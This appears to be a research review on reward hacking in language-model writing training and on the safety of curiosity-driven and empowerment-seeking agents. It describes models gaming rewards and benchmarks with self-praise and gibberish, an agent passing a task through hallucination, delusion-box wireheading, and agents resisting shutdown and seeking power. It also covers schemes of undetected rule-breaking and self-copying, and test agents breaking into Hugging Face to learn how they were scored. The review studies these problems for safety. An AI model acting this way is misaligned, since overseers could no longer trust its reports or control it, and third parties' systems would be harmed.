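| None | 6.89 | 1.23 | not given | not given |
| Scalar reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 | 1,872 | 417 |
| Pairwise judge | 8.29 | 3.84 | 1,292 | 58 |

The writing model trained with the scalar reward model learned to append long passages explaining or praising its own work, which account for over 60% of the difference in length. Some of its responses were also largely unreadable gibberish, yet it had the highest WritingBench score in the comparison, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 8.55. WritingBench was therefore open to the same kind of exploitation as the reward.

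Liao and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a model only on a writing-quality reward. The reward rose while the average response grew to more than 1,400 tokens. The share of prompts on which the model followed every checkable instruction, such as a word limit, fell from 83.4% to 80.4%.

Motwani and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter model score its own stories against a fixed rubric. Its reward rose steadily during training, but its win rate against the original model soon stopped improving. The model repeated phrases more often, and stray symbols appeared in some stories. One story says a reporter has covered small-town oddities "for", then breaks off into a row of underscores, a plus sign and a hash. The researchers count this as reward hacking, but they don't show that the symbols raised the score, so the symbols may be a side effect of training.

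In another experiment, they trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence or character development, for 200 steps. Performance on the chosen criterion kept improving, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

### Comparing drafts and changing the rubric

One fix is to reward a draft for beating other drafts instead of for its own score. Jia and colleagues' method picks one of the model's drafts at random as a reference, then gives +1 to each draft the judge ranks above it and −1 to the rest. It skips prompts where nearly all the drafts win or nearly all lose.

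Judging drafts against each other limits some tricks. If every draft ends with a paragraph of self-praise, the paragraph gives none of them an advantage. But a trick that appears in only some drafts can still help them win, and once it has spread to all of them, it stays unless the judge dislikes it.

Jia and colleagues' pairwise judge agreed with people on 57.5% of pairs of creative texts, compared with 64.7% for their scalar model, which had far more training data. The pairwise judge still withstood training better, so accuracy on existing texts is a poor guide to how well a judge will do so. However, the researchers also changed the training algorithm, so pairwise comparison may not be the only reason for the improvement.

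Motwani and colleagues compare drafts using a rubric that changes during training. The judge is a frozen copy of the original model, and a draft's reward on each criterion is the share of the other seven drafts that it beats. Training starts with one criterion, whether the story fits the prompt, and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones split the rest equally. This schedule is meant to shift the emphasis before the model learns to exploit any one criterion.

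On one fiction benchmark, a model trained with the fixed rubric and ordinary scores beat the original model 57.5% of the time. Switching to pairwise comparisons raised this to 69.6%, and adding the changing rubric raised it to 73.9%, so most of the gain came from the pairwise comparisons. The researchers put originality last among the criteria so that the model wouldn't pursue it at the expense of coherence, but three random orders did at least as well on this benchmark. The method also requires many judgments. Eight drafts form 28 pairs, so judging each pair once on all 13 criteria takes 364 verdicts per prompt.

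### Checking what can be checked

Some requirements of a writing task are easy to verify. Liao and colleagues give the example of an advertising slogan that must start with "X" and have no more than 15 words. A slogan that follows these rules scores 8.9 for quality and one that breaks them scores 9.0, so a reward based on quality alone would be higher for the unusable slogan.

Their repair mixes the quality score with a check by a second language model. Simply averaging the two signals isn't reliable, because a slogan that breaks the rules can still end up above the group's average. They instead calculate a penalty large enough to prevent this:

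δ = (n × m + n × γ − S) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of drafts, k the number that break a rule, m the highest score among those k, S the sum of all the scores, and γ the required distance below the average. Suppose a third slogan obeys the rules but scores 6.1, and γ is 1. The penalty is (27 + 3 − 24)/2 = 3, which lowers the rule-breaking slogan from 9.0 to 6.0. The new average is 7.0, so training now discourages the rule-breaking slogan and reinforces the one that scored 8.9.

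On a 32-billion-parameter model, this method raised the WritingBench score from 6.14 to 7.93 and the share of prompts on which the model followed every checkable instruction from 83.4% to 86.7%. Training on the check alone lowered the WritingBench score to 5.73. Such a check enforces only the rules someone has written down, so an empty slogan can pass it.

### Adding novelty or multiplying by it

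These repairs don't make the model's writing original unless a rubric includes originality as a criterion. The obvious solution is to add a novelty bonus, as for a game-playing agent. The table uses invented scores between 0 and 1 to compare adding novelty to quality with multiplying the two.

| Text | Quality score | Novelty score | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent but familiar story | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
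| Page of random letters | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

The random letters get the higher sum because their novelty makes up for their zero quality. Halving the weight on novelty would put the story ahead, by 0.75 to 0.5. But a beginner's story with a quality of 0.2 and a novelty of 0.3 would then score only 0.35, still below the letters. With the product, a text with zero quality scores zero, however novel it is. The language-model bonus given only for correct answers works the same way, with a quality of either 0 or 1.

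A novelty reward can also keep a model's drafts varied. The program measures each draft's novelty as its distance from the other drafts for the same prompt, then multiplies that by the draft's quality, so a strange draft gains from its strangeness only if it is also good. However, this can undervalue conventional work. A superb traditional story with a quality of 0.9 and a novelty of 0.1 scores 0.09, while a mediocre story with 0.4 for both scores 0.16.

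The more serious problem is that the quality score can be wrong. If a lenient judge gives the random letters 0.2 for quality instead of 0, their product is 0.20, which is higher than the competent story's. Literary nonsense of the kind Heilig tested might get 0.8 for quality and 0.9 for novelty, for a product of 0.72, four times the competent story's. Because multiplication makes the reward for novelty depend on the quality score, a text that the judge overrates for quality also earns the full reward for novelty.

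Motwani and colleagues added a representation-based bonus to the pairwise reward. A draft two standard deviations more unusual than average gained 0.2, while beating one more of the seven other drafts on every criterion added 0.14. The win rate against the original model fell from 73.9% to 60.0% on one benchmark and from 69.3% to 48.9% on another, while the score on a third rose slightly, from 80.9 to 82.2. They did not test multiplying the reward by the bonus, so it remains unknown whether that would have avoided the losses.

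*Training Emergent Joint Associations* (Singh, Singha and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward with no separate quality term. The reward combines four measures from psychological research on creativity: how unusual a text's associations are, how many there are, how many categories they cover, and how detailed they are. Language models grade each text with checklists. On a sample of stories, the reward correlated at 0.78 with human ratings of creativity, so it captured about 61% of the variation in those ratings. But a paragraph of far-fetched metaphors might score well on all four measures.

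After training, three models improved by 10–13% on a storytelling benchmark scored by another language model. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly circular, since similar models provide both the reward and the benchmark scores. Their programming results are more independent because they depend on whether code passes its tests. On those, two models improved by 7–8% and the third got 1.5% worse.

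### Gains that people noticed

Training on imperfect judges has still produced writing that people prefer. Li and colleagues asked people to compare stories for 300 new prompts, and Jia and colleagues did the same with 166 pieces of writing. The model that Jia and colleagues tested had learned from example texts before it trained with the pairwise judge.

| Study | Compared with | Better | Tie | Worse |
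|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Standard training with a scalar reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | The model before reinforcement learning | 28% | 64% | 8% |
| Jia and colleagues | Training with a scalar reward model | 17% | 72% | 11% |

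The first row is the best evidence that imperfect proxies can work. Training with a judge that disagreed with screenwriters on almost a third of pairs still produced a model whose stories people preferred about four times as often as the original model's. Judge quality also mattered. When Li and colleagues replaced only the judge with the weaker scalar model, people preferred the version with the better judge 62.7% of the time. Jia and colleagues' last comparison is much less conclusive, because the difference between its 28 wins and 18 losses could easily be chance.

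Motwani and colleagues had three annotators each compare 500 pairs of stories, one from the trained model and one from the original model. The annotators preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. The test only compared the trained model with the original, so it shows that training helped, but not that the changing rubric was responsible.

Comparing stories in pairs can't show whether a model keeps writing nearly the same story. Motwani and colleagues also measured the entropy of the model's word choices, which stayed at 93% of its original level with the changing rubric and 73% with the fixed one. But a model can vary its wording a lot and still give every story the same plot.

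## The safety of agents driven to explore

Designers want agents to explore as a means of finishing a task, but an exploration bonus rewards exploring as if it were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for one small example, that even a slight confusion of means with goals can badly distort an agent's behaviour. In the example, reaching the goal earns a large reward but leaves the agent in a neutral state for a very long time. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the agent must wait a million steps for another chance, so it averages 0.0001 per step. If the designer adds a reward of 0.001 for each step spent at the stage before the goal, the agent earns ten times as much by staying there.

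Shaping that preserves the best policy would prevent this, but it doesn't protect the agent or people nearby while the agent is learning. The game-playing agents that kept "dancing with skulls" lost little by dying, because the game started again. A delivery robot that explores a flight of stairs may fall and be too damaged to try again.

### States an agent can enter only once

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes ergodicity, where an agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They study asymptotically optimal agents. In any environment that a computer program could describe, such an agent eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position. They prove that if destruction is possible at all, the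 agent will almost certainly end up either destroyed or incapacitated.

Suppose the agent has pulled a lever five times and gained nothing. In some possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far, a sixth pull brings the maximum reward forever. If the agent never pulls the lever again, it fails in that environment, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning applies after every later pull, and to long sequences of actions as well as single pulls. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep trying everything for as long as the opportunities recur.

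Eventually, one of these attempts destroys the agent. If each attempt has a 1% chance of doing so, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. It can survive indefinitely only if it stops getting opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent without those opportunities incapacitated, because anything that can act freely in the real world can also find a way to destroy itself. They note that mental hospitals recognise that even a pen can be used this way.

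The proof assumes that no course of action brings almost the maximum reward forever, since an agent that had found one could safely stop exploring. The theorem also doesn't establish when the disaster would happen, and it doesn't apply to an agent that stops exploring, as an agent may do when its bonus fades.

Cohen and colleagues show that giving up on an option can be sensible, even though the agent might miss a large reward. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and he sensibly never tried. For a numerical example, suppose an agent can always get a reward of 0.5 per step. A second option gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 per step after that, and there is a 50% chance that it will never give anything. With a discount factor of 0.9, and values scaled so that a steady reward of 1 is worth 1, one try at the start is worth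 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying. After a failed try at step 100, the agent is about 99% sure that the option will never give a reward. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent does better to stop.

### Asking a mentor

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result without outside information. Plaut and colleagues also object to asymptotic optimality as a standard, because an agent that chooses Hell still meets it. Every action in Hell is equally bad, so any action the agent takes there is optimal.

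Designers can supply the missing information or limit the danger by letting the agent practise in a simulator, training it to copy an expert, or restricting it to actions it can probably reverse. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, such as a human pilot or surgeon. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn a lot from what the mentor does. When it keeps control, it takes the actions it expects to earn the most reward.

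They prove that Mentee's chance of handing control to the mentor falls to zero, because its initial uncertainty is finite, which limits how much it can learn. In the long run, it also earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. But Mentee is an ideal agent that considers every computable environment, so a real program can only approximate it. Mentee can also make a fatal mistake when it acts on its own. For example, if the mentor never goes near a cliff, Mentee may wrongly conclude that the edge is a shortcut.

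In a test on a 10 by 10 grid, each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 per step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. An approximate version of Mentee earned more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The test was an easy case because the mentor knew where every trap was.

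Plaut and colleagues' agent asks for help when its situation is unlike any it has seen, so unfamiliarity makes it cautious instead of earning it a bonus. They prove that both the number of questions and the agent's total shortfall compared with the mentor grow more slowly than the number of steps, T. This requires that what the agent learns in one state also applies, roughly, to similar ones. The limit on the total shortfall grows as

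T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants, the limit on the average shortfall after a million steps is 0.03 per step if n is 1, but 0.53 if n is 10. The guarantee is therefore weak for anything as complicated as a camera image. The method also needs a good measure of similarity, just as a novelty bonus does.

### The delusion box

A capable agent might also discover that it can change what it sees. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau consider what four ideal agents would do with a "delusion box", a program between the world and the agent's senses. The box resembles a reward wrapper, except that the agent can rewrite it at any time and it can change every observation as well as the reward.

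| What the agent seeks | What it does with the box |
|---|---|
| Reward | Shows itself the maximum reward at every step |
| A goal defined by its observations | Shows itself the goal |
| Correct predictions | Shows itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge | Mostly leaves the box alone |

The reward-seeking agent may use the box without being sure that it exists. If the agent expects an average reward of r without the box, it will use the box once it thinks the chance that the box exists is greater than 1/(2 − r), which is about 67% when r is 0.5.

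The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many of the worlds it might be in as it can. Suppose eight worlds are equally likely, and each reading of a real instrument rules out half of those that remain. After three readings, the agent knows which world it is in. If it instead uses the box to display a made-up reading, all eight worlds remain possible. Faking its observations would also hide the real ones, so using the box would work against the agent's goal.

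Ring and Orseau then suppose that the environment can alter the agent's own code. In a simplified case, the reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it can give itself the maximum reward for as long as its code stays intact. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, since an altered version might stop learning, but it keeps investigating the world. These arguments are informal and concern agents with unlimited computing power. Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" rather than theorems.

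### Noise and altered sensors

Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent chooses actions whose results are hard to predict. In a world without randomness, this helps the agent learn, because every surprising result rules out some possible worlds. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) points out that the same strategy leads to the noisy TV problem when the world is random. *AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates this in a small grid with a source of random signals beside the starting square. Agents that sought unpredictable observations stopped exploring and kept watching the noise.

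In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) solve this by rewarding expected information gain. They show that their agent doesn't treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. In the *AIXIjs* grid, an agent of this kind ignored the noise. But such an agent presumably avoids only the traps it has some reason to expect. Cohen and colleagues prove that some agents will end up destroyed or incapacitated, and two of these explore in much the same way, in bursts.

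A learned novelty bonus loses much of this protection. With random network distillation, a robot that holds a kaleidoscope in front of its camera could keep earning the bonus for a long time without going anywhere. A count bonus based on map coordinates is even easier to exploit if the agent can alter its position sensor, because each new false position earns the full bonus.

Rewarding learning progress would make random pictures less attractive, but an agent could still set itself puzzles. It might display number sequences that get harder as its predictions improve, and earn a reward for learning each one. Ring and Orseau's ideal agent would gain nothing from this, because it could work out in advance what any program it wrote would display. A real neural network can't do this, so it could make progress forever without learning anything about the outside world.

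*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* suggests a different defence, basing the agent's score on its model of the world instead of its raw observations. A robot that knows about the kaleidoscope would then get no credit for visiting new places. The method depends on an accurate model, and the paper gives the example of somebody who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. This is a particular problem for an exploring agent, because its model is least accurate in the places it knows least about.

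### An agent that hallucinated its goal

An agent playing NetHack, a game set in a dungeon full of monsters, found something very like a delusion box inside the game. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, had the language model Llama 2 compare pairs of messages from the game, such as "The door opens", and say which it preferred. They trained a reward model on these preferences and gave the agent the reward

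i = r / N^β

Here r is the reward model's score for the current message, N is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode, and β controls how quickly repetition lowers the reward. Messages with low scores get no reward. If β is 1, a message with a score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.3 when N is 3.

An agent trained on this reward alone scored higher in the game than one trained directly on the score. It also killed more monsters and stayed alive longer, much as a human player would try to.

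The researchers then combined it with a task reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. Success rose to about 30% on a task where no earlier agent had made real progress without human demonstrations. But the agent almost never left the first level. It survived there for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, which it killed and ate. This caused hallucinations that made monsters look like other characters. The agent approached the monsters without attacking until one looked like the oracle, and the program counted the task as complete.

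Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because neither reward produced the behaviour on its own, so testing each one separately would have missed the problem. The task reward already had a loophole, since it checked only what the nearby character looked like. From the language model's reward, the agent learned to survive long enough to reach that loophole.

The result was also fragile. When the researchers reworded the prompt for Llama 2 without really changing its meaning, the agent learned to go down and find the real oracle. In a version of the task that didn't count hallucinations, agents still did well, though they succeeded less often.

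### Empowerment and power

Empowerment, one of the measures that Matusch and colleagues compared with human play, can also serve as a reward. Its usual definition is

E = max I(A; S′)

A is a sequence of actions, S′ is the state that follows, and I is the mutual information between them, or how many bits of information the final state gives about the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. An agent that can reach eight places in a locked room has 3 bits of empowerment. If a key lets it reach 32 places, it has 5 bits, and if somebody switches it off, it has 0.

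An agent with this reward therefore has a reason to keep the key and avoid the off switch, even if it has no other goal. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that an agent can seek power directly because of such a drive, and not only because power helps it earn other rewards. If two regions offer equal short-term rewards, an agent that seeks empowerment prefers the one where it has more control.

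They also claim more broadly that an ideal reward-maximising agent maximises empowerment as it learns. Their proof doesn't really show this. In their equations, the estimated empowerment equals the true empowerment minus the gap between the agent's current policy and the ideal one. Suppose the true value is 3 bits and the gap is 1, so the estimate is 2. As the agent learns, the gap closes and the estimate rises to 3, but the agent could still be in the same locked room. They ran no experiments that might settle the question.

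Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the leading arguments that AI systems will seek power, which rely on the idea that power helps with almost any final goal. Even if that challenge succeeds, it offers little reassurance about empowerment, which rewards an agent directly for control, whether or not control helps with any other goal.

Whether this control amounts to power in the ordinary sense depends partly on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent maximising empowerment over a few steps can end up just balancing a pole, but over years it could acquire money and computers and prevent people from interfering. The formula also ignores how much each outcome matters. An agent that can set 20 light switches has 20 bits of empowerment, while one that can only choose between war and peace has 1 bit.

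Some researchers want AI to increase people's power instead of its own. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) cautiously suggests that this could be safer than having an agent maximise a utility function directly. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) argues that useful safety properties, such as letting people correct the agent, would follow from such an objective without separate rules. Goodhart's law still applies, because an agent could raise the measured power while people lost a kind of power the measure leaves out.

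### Rewards that depend on the agent's internal state

Steven Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design* (2025), calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. One of his examples of a non-behaviorist reward is curiosity. If two robots open the same door and see the same room, only the one that expected something else gets a reward for surprise. Some novelty bonuses are closer to behaviorist rewards, such as a bonus for visiting new map squares, which an outside observer could calculate from a record of the agent's path.

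Byrnes thinks behaviorist rewards will eventually lead capable agents to scheme, by appearing cooperative while looking for chances to escape control. A penalty for stealing is in practice a penalty for getting caught. An agent that breaks small rules without detection keeps its reward, so it learns that undetected rule-breaking is good. Byrnes expects the agent to extend this to much worse behaviour, such as secretly copying itself onto the internet. People differ because some of their rewards respond to their thoughts. For example, knowing that a friend is suffering hurts even if the friend is far away and nobody would blame you.

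The first part of this argument is hard to dispute, since a reward can't respond to something it doesn't detect. The step from small violations to an escape is a prediction, mainly about a kind of brain-like AI that nobody has yet built. Byrnes expects it to hold for language models too if most of their ability comes from reinforcement learning.

A curiosity reward doesn't solve the problem he describes. It depends on the agent's internal state, but it measures errors or gaps in the agent's knowledge, not dishonesty or a willingness to cause harm. The agent gets the same reward for reading a file with permission as for stealing it. If the reward is raw prediction error and the agent can influence its own training, the agent even has a reason to keep its predictions poor.

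### Is curiosity safer than a fixed goal?

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it is the least likely to deceive itself. Orseau adds in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that it needs no teacher to reward it. One could also argue that a curious agent would want to preserve a complicated world, including people, because there is more to learn from it, whereas an agent with a fixed goal might destroy anything that didn't serve it.

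The argument that a curious agent would preserve what it studies is weaker than it sounds. An agent that wants to read every book has a reason to protect a library only until it has read and stored them all. People might stay interesting for longer, but an agent can be interested in people without caring about them. An experiment on unwilling patients can provide information that no volunteer would agree to provide. Orseau and colleagues' agent avoids traps that would stop it from learning, but a disaster for people might not stop it.

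An agent searching for information can also breach other people's security. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR investigated in August and found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test's scoring worked. They probably sought this information in order to pass the test. An agent that valued information for its own sake would have had a reason to keep looking after it passed.

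Curiosity might at least run out eventually, because an agent with finite uncertainty has only a finite amount to learn. The proof about Mentee relies on this fact. But an agent studying the whole world could have an enormous amount to learn. Ring and Orseau's agent also tries to maximise its knowledge at some distant future time, which could give it a reason to spend the intervening years acquiring laboratories and computers. Some fixed goals, such as fetching one cup of coffee, are much more limited, though an agent told to maximise its reward forever has no natural stopping point.

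Resistance to the delusion box helps a designer who wants an agent to investigate the world, but it doesn't clearly make the agent safer. An agent that has replaced its observations with a perfect score has reason to act on the outside world only to protect that arrangement. A knowledge-seeking agent has the same reason to protect itself, and it also has reason to act on the rest of the world to learn more about it.
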